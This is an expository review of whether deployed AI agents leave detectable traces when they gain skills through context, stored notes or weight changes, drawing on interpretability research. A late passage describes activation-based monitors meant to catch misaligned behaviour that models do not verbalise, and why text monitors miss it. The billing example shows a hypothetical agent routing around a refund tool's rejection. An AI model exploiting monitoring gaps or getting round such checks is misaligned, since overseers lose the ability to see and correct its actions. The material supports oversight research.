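# Whether AI Systems Leave Observable Traces When They Learn New Skills After Release

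## How a system can learn after release, and what counts as a trace

Deployment-time skill acquisition occurs when an AI system becomes able to do something after release that it could not reliably do at release. Developers can cause this by training the underlying model further. A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time in response to the text it has received. A system built on one can also gain skills without any change to the model, because the model's behaviour depends on that text, which changes when a user supplies examples, the system saves notes from earlier work, or someone connects a new tool. A practical question is whether the people responsible for the system could tell that it had gained a skill. A trace is any evidence that it has, such as a saved file, a log entry, a pattern in the model's internal computations or a rise in the system's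 success rate.

### The parts of a deployed system

The core of such a system is a mathematical function. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe it as a mapping from a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a score for each token that might come next. The function's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. Developers normally fix these before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The company may later collect feedback and train a new version, but the released model, called a frozen model, does not learn while people are using it.

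The function's only input is its context window, the text it can process at one time. The window holds instructions, the user's messages, tool results and the model's earlier output. One exchange of input and output is a turn, and the turns that share a context window make up a session.

Engineers build a scaffold (also called a harness) around the model. This is ordinary software that supplies tools, memory and standing instructions, and runs the loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. A model with a scaffold that lets it act on some environment is an agent. The operator is whoever runs or oversees the whole system, which can be the model's developer, the company that deploys it or the host of the computers. These may be different organisations, and each may have access to a different part of what the agent does.

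Much of an agent's ability can come from its scaffold. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to add a feature to a large codebase. With the model alone, the structure of the code, the team's conventions and the state of the work all have to fit into one fragile prompt. The job becomes easier with a project memory, documents that set out the team's procedures, and a harness that orders the steps and checks the results, though the model may be the same.

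*Learning by Doing* (2026), which presents a method for turning records of past runs into reusable procedures, describes the default, in which an agent has no memory and starts each run from the same weights and prompt, so success in one run does not help the next. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that writes and revises its own procedures, concludes that when the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input.

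### Three levels of learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort the ways of learning after release by the thing that carries the change. They distinguish three levels:

1. In-context learning. Information builds up over the turns of a session and affects later responses, but does not outlast the session.
2. Storage-based learning. The system writes to an external store, such as files or a database, and reads from it in later turns or sessions. Chatbot memory belongs here, and so do skill files, which are stored procedures that an agent loads when a task calls for them.
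3. Parameter-based learning. The system's parameters, usually the model's weights, change in response to what it meets in use.

Systems can combine these, and a store can serve one user or all of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from the developer and one-off fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) because neither is continuous adaptation to experience.

The focus here is on in-context and storage-based learning, with weight changes included for contrast because they are a much harder case. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that if an agent retrieves a harmful document, someone can delete it. Removing harmful patterns from the weights requires altering the parameters themselves, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* similarly distinguishes legible updates in text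 from inscrutable ones in weights, though it treats this as a spectrum and allows that people may learn to interpret some weight changes.

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify an agent that modifies its own architecture as parameter-based. But if the agent changes its scaffold's code, people can read the new version and restore the old one. As a trace, a rewritten scaffold is therefore more like a changed notes file than like changed weights.

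### Learning as a change of state

The same paper supplies a compact notation. Let z(s,t) be the system's internal state after turn t of session s. The state can include earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights and settings. When an input x arrives, the system draws its output from a probability distribution,

p(· | z(s,t), x)

where the dot stands for any output the system could produce. An update rule then takes the input, the output and any feedback from the environment, and yields the next state. In a system with no learning at any level, z(s,t) = z(0,0) for every s and t. The same question then gets the same distribution of answers on the first day and the three-hundredth, which is the assumption behind a snapshot evaluation, a test of the system as released whose result stands thereafter.

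In-context learning makes the system's state z vary with t, but each new session starts again from z(0,0). With a store, later sessions can start from a different state than the first. The weights, which are one component of z, don't change in either case. A system can therefore change while its model stays frozen, and some of the disagreement about whether deployed AI "learns" is probably about whether people mean the model or the system.

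*Memento-Skills* has a formula for the storage case. Writing q for the situation the agent faces, a for an action and M for the store:

π(a | q, M) = Σ μ(c | q, M) · p_LLM(a | q, c), summed over every item c in M

Here μ is the probability that the retrieval step picks item c, and p_LLM is the frozen model's behaviour with that item in its context window. Adding a useful item to M changes the agent's overall behaviour π, but not p_LLM.

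A trace here is any observable that depends on the change in z. This definition is broad, and z changes for many reasons unrelated to skill. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish capabilities (what a system can potentially do) from factual knowledge (such as a customer's billing record) and affordances (such as tools and permissions). An agent that has stored a customer's last invoice is in a new state but has no new skill. Evidence of a change is therefore easier to find than evidence of a new skill.

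### A new skill, or an old one brought out

Harding and Sharadin argue that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By this definition, a lucky success is not enough, and a failure under one particular prompt does not show that the capability is missing. A success can also be a coincidence. For example, a model instructed to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right without doing any addition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a more statistical definition, under which a capability is present if the average score over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline, even after small changes of wording.

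That paper also divides the capabilities a model does not show into latent ones, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which require training. Bringing out a latent capability is elicitation rather than acquisition. Taken strictly, this division implies that a frozen model never acquires anything, because whatever a prompt can produce was already latent. This seems wrong for an agent that has spent a week learning how a company's software works and has saved what it found.

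Specifying what has the skill resolves the problem. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, argues that a claim about a capacity should state what has it, at what time, for which family of tasks, and with which permitted inputs and resources. Wu adds that a run that keeps its memory is not interchangeable with one that resets it. In the example, the system made up of the model and its files has gained a skill, but the model alone has not. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the bare function and treat the scaffold as background conditions, but they regard this choice as largely conventional and allow that a complex scaffold may amount to a new model. For an operator, it is more useful to attribute the skill to the system, since the system performs the tasks.

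Wu also warns that proof that a system has a skill it once acquired is not proof that it can acquire another. Suppose two programs have the same map of six locations and the same route-finding method, so they give the same answer to every question about that map. Both then receive reports on which of the fifteen possible links exist in a different network. One builds a new map from the reports and the other keeps its old one. Testing them on the first map could not have revealed this difference.

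Even when it is clear what has the capability, eliciting a latent capability and acquiring a new one look much alike from outside. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) notes that a latent capability may be indistinguishable from an absent one when the only evidence is behaviour, and that accuracy can climb with more data in either case. A poor result at release does not show that a capability was absent, because *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) observes that people have repeatedly drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

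Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that could separate the two during fine-tuning. Excess description length is

EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n · L_test(θ*)

The sum adds up the model's prediction error on each of n training examples, measured just before the model trains on example i. The subtracted part is the error that the fully trained model, θ*, would make on n fresh examples. The difference is the generalisable information that the model absorbed from the data. *Bits That Count* applies this measure and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example. Very small changes to a model can also elicit capabilities. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of a performance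 gap.

These tools are for someone who controls the training. An operator watching a frozen model has no training errors to add up, and the length of a saved note is a poor substitute. Five lines may contain a fact the model could not have known, or a reminder to do something it could already do, such as checking a total before sending it. Acquisition is clearest when the content was private or did not exist when training ended.

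### Four tests of a trace

Suppose an AI support agent at an internet provider gets a complaint from a customer who paid twice after switching plans mid-month. The refund tool rejects the claim, and the manual does not cover the case. After several failed attempts, the agent finds that the refund goes through if it first closes the invoice for the old plan and then files the credit under the code for the new one. It saves five lines about this in a notes file. A week later, in a new session, it opens the file and settles a similar complaint on the first attempt.

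The provider could learn of this from several kinds of evidence. Each has to pass four tests:

1. Existence: does the learning produce this evidence at all?
2. Retention: does the evidence last until someone looks for it?
3. Access: can the operator reach it?
4. Diagnostic value: does it separate "learned" from "did not learn"?

The note exists only because the agent wrote it. If the agent had settled the refund without saving a note, the failed attempts and the final success would still have passed through the context window and the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing text. Activations are lost unless someone records them, and the context window is lost when the session ends. A run log, the recorded sequence of prompts, outputs, tool calls and results, lasts as long as the provider's deletion rules allow. A trace can therefore outlast the skill it records,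 as when the agent saves no note but the log survives.

The provider can open the notes file if the file is stored on its own servers, but the company that developed the model may never receive the file.

Diagnostic value is the hardest test to pass, and it has a standard mathematical form, the likelihood ratio:

P(observation | skill acquired) / P(observation | not acquired)

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that the agent has the skill by this ratio gives the odds after the observation. An observation that is equally likely whether or not the agent has the skill has a ratio of 1 and, as *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes, leaves the odds unchanged.

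Some made-up figures show how much this matters. Suppose the provider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent has found a procedure that works in general. The agent writes a confident note 90% of the time when it has found one, and 60% of the time when it only got lucky. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the note raises the probability from 20% to about 27%. Now suppose the provider ignores the note's wording and instead tests a fresh session, with the file available, on a new complaint of the same kind. If success is 90% likely with the skill and 10% likely without it, the ratio is 9. One success then raises the probability from 20% to about 69%, and a second, independent success raises it to about 95%.

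With the figures above, the ratio for a missing note is 0.1/0.4, or one quarter, which counts against the agent having the skill. For an agent that never writes notes, the ratio is 1, so an empty folder is not evidence either way.

The provider should also run the new complaint without the file. If the agent still succeeds, the note did not make the difference, and the agent may have had the ability from the start. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) makes a similar comparison in a simulated bank's customer service, a setting close to the billing case. Its agents have frozen weights and receive no business rules in advance. The learning agent saves lessons to an external store after each conversation. A comparison agent can search the same policy documents but keeps nothing between attempts, so it cannot improve from one to the next. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for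 the company behind the memory system. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), on models that update themselves during use, likewise calls for behavioural tests of any claim to memory, using matched systems with explicit memory for comparison.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. The researchers left thirteen copies of a coding agent on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with no assigned task. Each agent's session reset every hour, and only its files carried over. The agents filled these files with techniques, and the researchers asked whether they have learned or "merely narrate having done so". The records fit the behaviour. Twelve agents noted a way to combine a jump with a move, and the one without such a note never set foot on a raised platform. But this is a correlation, and an agent that spent its time drawing patterns on the ground would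 have had little occasion to note the technique or climb a platform.

The stronger evidence came from editing the files. When the researchers removed the entries on a technique, performance fell on the task that needed it, but performance improved when they removed a false belief that an agent had recorded as fact. Both kinds of entry had lasted and could be inspected, so an operator who only counted entries would have counted the false belief as a learned skill.

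## Learning from the prompt, and what it changes inside the model

An agent that keeps no notes can still learn within a session. Suppose the billing agent settles a double-payment complaint and gets a similar one an hour later in the same session. Its failed attempts and eventual success are still in the context window, so it can go straight to the procedure that worked. This is in-context learning, and it leaves no file. Any trace would be in the text in the window, the agent's behaviour, or the model's activations.

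### How examples change the output

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, use the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →". A model that continues with "light" has picked up from three examples that the task is to give opposites. It does so in four steps:

1. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (thousands of them in a modern model).
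2. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, in which each block begins with attention. Attention compares the vector at the current position, here the last arrow, with the vectors at earlier positions, and adds in the most information from the positions that match best.
3. A second network in the block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes the result at each position separately.
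4. After the last block, the model turns the vector at the last arrow into a score for every possible next token.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, write out the attention step for a simplified case:

A(C, x) = v_x + Σ (q_x · k_i) v_i, summed over every token i in C

Here x is the current token and C is the context before it. The query q_x represents what the current position is matching on, the key k_i represents what token i can be matched by, and the value v_i is the information that token i contributes. The product q_x · k_i is a number that sets how much of v_i enters the sum. With no context, only v_x remains. Full-scale models also rescale these products so they add up to one.

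The model computes all these vectors with fixed weights. Different examples produce different keys and values, which change the sum and therefore the output. During the session, the server normally keeps the keys and values in memory so that the model does not have to recompute them for every new token. It frees that memory afterwards, sometimes after a delay in case someone sends the same prompt again.

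Anyone who has both the prompt and the weights can reverse this loss, even long after the session. Because the model is frozen, running the same text through the same weights gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Storing the activations directly would take far more space than storing the text. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, produces a vector of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers for each token. At two bytes per number, that is about 260 kilobytes per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for a session of 10,000 tokens, whose text would fit in about 40 kilobytes. Access to the activations therefore depends mostly on whether someone kept the prompt.

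### Recognising a task and learning a new one

The training data of any large language model includes thousands of pairs of opposites. The three examples in the prompt above therefore probably teach the model nothing about opposites and only indicate which of many familiar tasks to perform. This is elicitation in the sense used earlier. The harder case is a task that the model was not exposed to in training.

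Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied both cases in small transformers that they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly which tasks the models had seen. In one experiment each task is a biased die, and each training sequence is a series of rolls of one die. The model has to predict the next roll without being told which die is in use. A model that only recognises known dice would predict

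P(a | rolls so far) = Σ P(a | die k) · P(die k | rolls so far), summed over the training dice

where a is a face of the die. The second factor is the probability of each die given the evidence, which Bayes' rule supplies.

Such a model can only predict a blend of the dice it was trained on. Suppose none of those dice lands on six more than half the time, but a new die does so 80% of the time. The model will never give six a probability above 50%, however many rolls are in the prompt. A model that counts how often each face comes up will get close to 80% with enough rolls.

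Yan and colleagues trained their models on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks that shared the other 10%. The models' predictions were closer to the blend when there were few rare tasks, and closer to counting when there were many and training was longer. The same shift appeared in linear regression and in Markov chains, sequences where the next symbol depends only on the current one. A single model can also both recognise the common tasks and work out unfamiliar ones from the context.

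Behaviour can distinguish the two modes here because the researchers could choose a die that no blend of the training dice would match. For a commercial model, nobody has a complete list of the tasks in its training data, so an improvement after a few examples could come from either mode, which is the reason to look inside the model.

### The implicit weight change

In ordinary machine learning, a model learns when training changes its weights. Dherin and colleagues proved that, for one transformer block, the effect of a context on the output is the same as that of a particular change to the MLP's first weight matrix, W:

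ΔW = W(A(C,x) − A(x))A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

A(C,x) is the attention output with the context, and A(x) is the output without it. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A(x). The block gives the same output with the context and W as it does without the context and with W + ΔW.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Let W = [[1,1],[0,1]], written row by row, and let A(x) = (1,0). Suppose the context holds one token with value vector (0,1), and its match with the query is 2. Attention then adds 2 × (0,1) to A(x), so A(C,x) = (1,2).

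- With the context and the original weights, the MLP's first step gives W(1,2) = (1·1 + 1·2, 0·1 + 1·2) = (3,2).
- For the other route, the context has added (0,2), and W(0,2) = (2,2). Multiplying this column by the row (1,0), and dividing by ‖A(x)‖² = 1, gives ΔW = [[2,0],[2,0]]. The new matrix is W + ΔW = [[3,1],[2,1]], and applying it to A(x) = (1,0) also gives (3,2).

Everything after this step is the same in both cases, so the outputs agree. Each row of ΔW is a multiple of the row (1,0), which makes it a rank-one matrix.

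An inspector would find no altered weights after a session. Dherin and colleagues call the weight change implicit because the computer never carries it out. It multiplies by the original W throughout, and ΔW describes an alternative calculation that would have given the same answer.

ΔW also depends on the query, and a patch computed for one query can be useless for another, even with the same context. Suppose a second query has A(x) = (0,1) and the same context token now has a match of 1, so that A(C,x) = (0,2). The formula gives ΔW = [[0,1],[0,1]], which shares no non-zero column with the first patch. Applying the first patch to the second query therefore gives (1,1), the same output the model would produce with no context, when the correct answer is (2,2).

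An operator could calculate ΔW, but only by running the model with the context, which requires having the prompt. ΔW is also a poor test for learning. Dherin and colleagues note that the equivalence holds for any prompt, even one with no examples of a task, and for any weights, including the random ones a model has before training. Even a page of nonsense would give a non-zero ΔW. A non-zero value shows only that the context affected the output, which it almost always does.

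The size of the change from one example to the next might be more informative. In small transformers performing linear regression, Dherin and colleagues found that each further example changed the implied weights less, with the changes approaching zero. When they trained the same weights directly on the same examples, the error fell in a similar way and the weight changes pointed in similar directions. Dherin and colleagues suggest monitoring the implied changes during generation as a possible early sign of hallucination. But shrinking changes wouldn't be enough to show that a model had learned a skill, because the changes would also shrink if it had settled on a wrong rule.

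Part of the resemblance to training comes from how the changes are described. The paper writes the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, but notes that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way. The connection is stronger in a special case with simplified attention and hand-picked weights, where reading the examples is exactly equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error.

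The basic theorem assumes an attention-like layer followed directly by a network that begins with a weight matrix. A(x) must not be zero, since the formula divides by its squared length. Many other matrices would reproduce the output, and the formula gives the smallest one that reproduces the MLP's first step. Practical transformers are more complicated, notably because they have skip connections, which carry a block's input around the attention and MLP and add it back in. Dherin and colleagues handle these complications by changing a bias (a vector that the MLP adds at the end) as well as the matrix.

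*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the proof to every token position, to blocks beyond the first, and to the normalisation steps that standard transformers use. Its tests were on small regression models. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covered designs such as Gemma and Llama, which have no bias to adjust. Its method changes a scaling vector instead, which works as long as no entry of the MLP's output before scaling is zero. A whole model is patched one block at a time. Once the first block gives the right output, the second receives the right input, and so on.

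Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, with prompts such as a request for a Martian weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. Without the prompt, the patched model produced the same text as the original model did with it, and its scores for possible next tokens were nearly identical. But the researchers had to recompute the patches for every token, and each set incorporated the prompt and all the text generated so far.

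Someone could make a lasting version on purpose. Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed patch to up to 100 queries that shared a context. In a one-block regression model, the patch approximated the context's effect on queries outside the fitted set, and the approximation improved as more queries were fitted. If a developer installed such a patch, the weights would differ from those at release, so the usual methods for comparing two versions of a model would apply, which they don't for in-context learning because it leaves no second version to compare. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, for example, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base version and use the differences to find behaviours that the extra training introduced.

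### Task vectors and function vectors

Unlike ΔW, the activations are numbers the computer actually produces. To test whether they contain the task, researchers remove the examples and check whether the model can still do the task with the activations alone.

In the procedure Dong and colleagues describe, the researcher runs the prompt with the opposites and copies the vector at the last arrow from a layer near the middle of the model. This copy is the task vector. The researcher then gives the model a new prompt with no examples, such as "big →", and replaces the vector at the arrow with the copy. If the model now answers "small", the vector carried enough information to specify the task.

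Function vectors are closely related. Researchers average the outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) over many prompts for the same task, then add the result to the model's activations on a new prompt. Yan and colleagues criticize such methods as largely ad hoc. Researchers choose the layer and component by trial and error, and different definitions have sometimes led to contradictory results.

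In tests on Llama-13B, an older open model, Dong and colleagues found that injecting a single vector produced much of the improvement in accuracy that examples in the prompt did. Averaged over five groups of tasks, the model answered about 10% of questions correctly with neither examples nor the vector, 72% with the vector, and 82% with four ordinary examples in the prompt. Accuracy with the vector was highest on simple algorithmic tasks (86%) and linguistic ones such as forming plurals (85%).

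It did much worse on tasks that run in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter, where a becomes A and B becomes b. The results below are from Llama-7B, with ten examples used for each prompt or vector.

| Task | One direction: examples / vector | Reverse: examples / vector | Both together: examples / vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
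| English to French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |
| Present tense to gerund | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |

On the letter task, the vector led the model to produce the right letter but no longer in the right case, so its score was close to chance.

Dong and colleagues explain this by conjecturing that a task vector acts like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. In the simplified transformers they analyse, a single example can only give the model a rank-one rule for turning inputs into outputs, which means that every output is a multiple of one fixed vector. If the rule has to turn x into y and y into x, then x and y are both multiples of that vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the rule again gives x = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. Such a rule can therefore only copy its input or reverse its sign. This fits two exceptions in the experiments,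 where the vector reached 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, which may be stored as something like a change of sign.

The proof applies to the simplified models, and its extension to Llama rests on this pattern of failures and on similar patterns of attention. The failure matters for monitoring whether or not the proof explains it. Given examples, the model did the letter task perfectly, but an observer who judged by the task vector would have concluded that the ability was mostly absent. Dong and colleagues improved the results somewhat by injecting a different vector at every arrow of a prompt that also contained examples. With four examples, accuracy on the two-way tasks was 67% without vectors, 70% with one and 73% with several.

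A successful injection is good evidence that the activations contain the task, since the researcher changed only the vector and the model then performed the task. But it doesn't show that the model learned the task from the prompt. Any such model can already translate into French and form plurals because of its training, and the vector may only select one of these skills.

### Probes for what a request requires

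A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a fitted weight, then adds up the results and a constant (w · h + b). It gives one label if the total is positive and another if it is negative. Fitting a probe requires examples with known labels, but afterwards it can run on every request with little compute.

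Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, fitted probes to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. Each request has three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs computation, and whether it would change something in the world, such as by making a booking. The probes use the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In tests on four open models, probes fitted on 1,600 requests predicted all three labels correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 other requests, depending on the model.

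The probes detected more than keywords. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 misleading requests, including one that mentions a report titled "Current Stock", gives the number of cables it lists, and asks for that number. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is in the request. On this set, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points. They also did substantially better than the models did when asked to classify the same requests in words. An operator may therefore get a less accurate answer by asking an agent what a job requires than by probing its activations.

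Still, these labels describe the request. A complaint about a double payment needs outside information and a change to a customer's account whether or not the billing agent has found the procedure that works. The probe should therefore give the same reading in both cases, which makes its likelihood ratio for the new skill about 1.

Researchers could try to fit a probe for the skill, using activations from sessions in which the agent later succeeded or failed. But if all the successes came from sessions with an earlier complaint in the context window, the probe might learn to detect the complaint instead of the skill. The data would therefore have to include sessions where the agent had seen such a complaint and learned nothing useful from it. Fitting the probe would also require many labelled cases of a skill that, by assumption, nobody knew about beforehand.

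### Translating activations into text

Tools that describe activations in ordinary language avoid part of this problem, because nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present one that they developed at the AI company Anthropic. It has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured by

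FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

FVE is the fraction of variance explained. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The tools in the paper score 0.6 to 0.8, so a good deal of what is in an activation is missing from the text.

Anthropic explains in a plain-language account that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so we can't directly check whether a description is accurate. The reconstruction score is a substitute, but it doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by first training both parts on summaries of ordinary passages.

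The researchers have some causal evidence that the tool's descriptions correspond to something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the tool's description of the activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines.

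The descriptions also contain false details. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims are more likely to be true when they recur over several neighbouring tokens.

This kind of error is a problem for detecting a new skill. Suppose the tool described the billing agent's activations as concerning a duplicate charge and an old invoice. The description would get the theme right but miss the skill, which consists of details such as which invoice to close first and which code to use. Even a fully correct description might only repeat what the agent had read earlier in the session. To show that the agent was about to use the procedure, the operator would have to change the corresponding part of the activation and see whether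 the agent's next action changed too.

A related tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate map to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present the work as preliminary. A readable intermediate step would help to show that the agent was applying a procedure, but not when the agent had learned it.

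Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, but activations could also be used to monitor models in use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to research that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that only read text may miss more. Lindsey considers it more urgent, as a result, to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team says it is targeting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. A monitor built for that purpose would not be expected to flag a harmless new skill, and it might not flag a dangerous one until the model began to use it.

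### Telling a new task from a known one

Yan and colleagues came closest to a detector of new learning when they examined the activations of their small models in both modes. For a familiar task, the activation vector in the middle layers is roughly the sum of an overall average, a contribution from the current token, and a blend of the task vectors for the training tasks. Each task's share of the blend closely follows the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to that task. As evidence for one die builds up, the activations move towards the task vector for that die.

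In models trained with enough variety, the activations for an unfamiliar task are almost at right angles to all the vectors for the common tasks. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this alone is weak evidence, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles.

They therefore intervened by suppressing particular directions in the models' activations. In the dice experiment, suppressing the directions of the common tasks removed all of the model's gain from context on those tasks, but only 12% of its gain on unfamiliar dice. Suppressing a different small set of directions, found by optimisation, removed 96% of the gain on unfamiliar dice and 4% of the gain on the common ones. Suppressing random directions made a difference of about 3%. The regression and Markov-chain experiments gave the same pattern. In these models, then, recognising a task and working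 out a new one causally depend on largely different directions in the activations.

It is less clear that the models acquire a skill. Training on many dice taught them to count faces, and they apply the same method to each new die. From the context they learn that die's bias, which is arguably a fact and not a capability. An agent that discovers a refund procedure by trial and error is doing something more complicated.

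Yan and colleagues also looked at 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The familiar tasks included translating English to French, and the unfamiliar ones changed the input word or the answer in an unnatural way. The same pattern appeared in nearly all the models, though Gemma-3-4B was an exception. As examples accumulated, prompts for familiar tasks moved towards the matching task vector, while prompts for the altered tasks stayed almost at right angles to the familiar tasks' vectors. These results are observational, and the researchers say that causal tests in pretrained models remain to be done.

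To use this as an alarm, an operator would need task vectors for everything the model could already do. One test, on Qwen2.5-7B, used three familiar tasks. An activation at right angles to those three might belong to a new task, to a fourth task that the model knew from training but the researchers had left off the list, or to a task at which the model was failing. Measuring performance could rule out failure, but there is no complete list of a large model's existing skills.

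The method also depends on the activations containing a compact summary of the task. Yan and colleagues built a case where they don't, by hiding a string of balanced brackets among random symbols. To predict the next bracket, a model has to keep track of brackets that may have opened much earlier. No short summary was enough to account for the activations. Even the running count of open brackets left 58% to 84% of their variation unexplained, compared with about 3% for the full string so far. Many of the skills that an agent learns at work are procedures in which a late step depends on an early one, so they may be more like the brackets than the dice.

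## Notes, skill files and other stored memory

If the billing agent writes its refund procedure to a file before the session ends, both a later session and the operator can read it in ordinary language, and nobody has to look for it in the agent's activations. This makes an external store the most convenient place to look for a new skill. But an entry shows only that the agent wrote something. The system has gained a skill only if later sessions find the entry, use it, and succeed because of it.

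### How an agent builds a skill library

The approach goes back to Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft and saved the programs that worked so that it could reuse them. *Memento-Skills* applies it to a wider range of tasks. Each skill has a folder with a description of the procedure, in a file called SKILL.md, along with prompts and helper programs. The agent starts with a few simple skills, such as searching the web, and handles each task in five steps:

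1. Observe. The agent receives the task, together with general tips from earlier failures.
2. Read. A router, which is a separate model that predicts which skill will work, chooses one from the library. If none is suitable, the agent can write a new one.
3. Act. The frozen model carries out the task with the skill in its context window.
4. Feedback. A judge compares the result with the correct answer.
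5. Write. The system updates the skill's utility score and, after a failure, revises the library.

The utility score is the share of attempts that succeeded:

utility = successes / (successes + failures)

After a failed attempt, a language model reads the record and identifies the skill most responsible for the failure. The system usually rewrites that skill's files, for example by adding a safeguard or an alternative method. If the skill has been tried enough times and its score is too low, the system restructures the whole folder or creates a new skill. It can also invent a test case, run the revised skill on it, and restore the earlier version if it fails. Then it tries the original task again.

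Memento was 13.7 percentage points more accurate than a static baseline on GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants, and 20.8 points more accurate on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The relative gains were 26% and 116%, which imply that accuracy rose from about 52% to 66% on GAIA and from about 18% to 39% on the exam. Skills carried over best to new questions when the skill library was divided by subject in the same way as the benchmark.

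A success changes only the utility score, while a failure can produce a new tip, a rewritten file and a new folder. This matters to an operator because the skill with the longest revision history may be one that still doesn't work. A skill that worked from the start has an unchanged file and a rising score.

The score can also mislead because the published algorithm keeps the old counts when it rewrites a skill. Suppose a skill succeeds twice in ten attempts, the system rewrites it, and the new version succeeds nine times in the next ten. The score is then 11/20, or 55%, which matches neither version's success rate. An operator who wants to know when the skill appeared needs separate counts for each version of the file.

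### Learning from ordinary feedback

The judge in these tests has the correct answers, which a working agent usually lacks. Tablan and colleagues studied two kinds of feedback that a business might have. In their simulated bank, the agent learns whether it handled a case correctly, and with the second kind of feedback it also learns what it should have done when it failed. It then writes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". The agent starts with an empty store and attempts all 97 tasks once before repeating any, for a total of four attempts at each. An attempt succeeds if it leaves the bank's database in the correct final state.

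| Model and feedback | Success rate, all attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, verdict only | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

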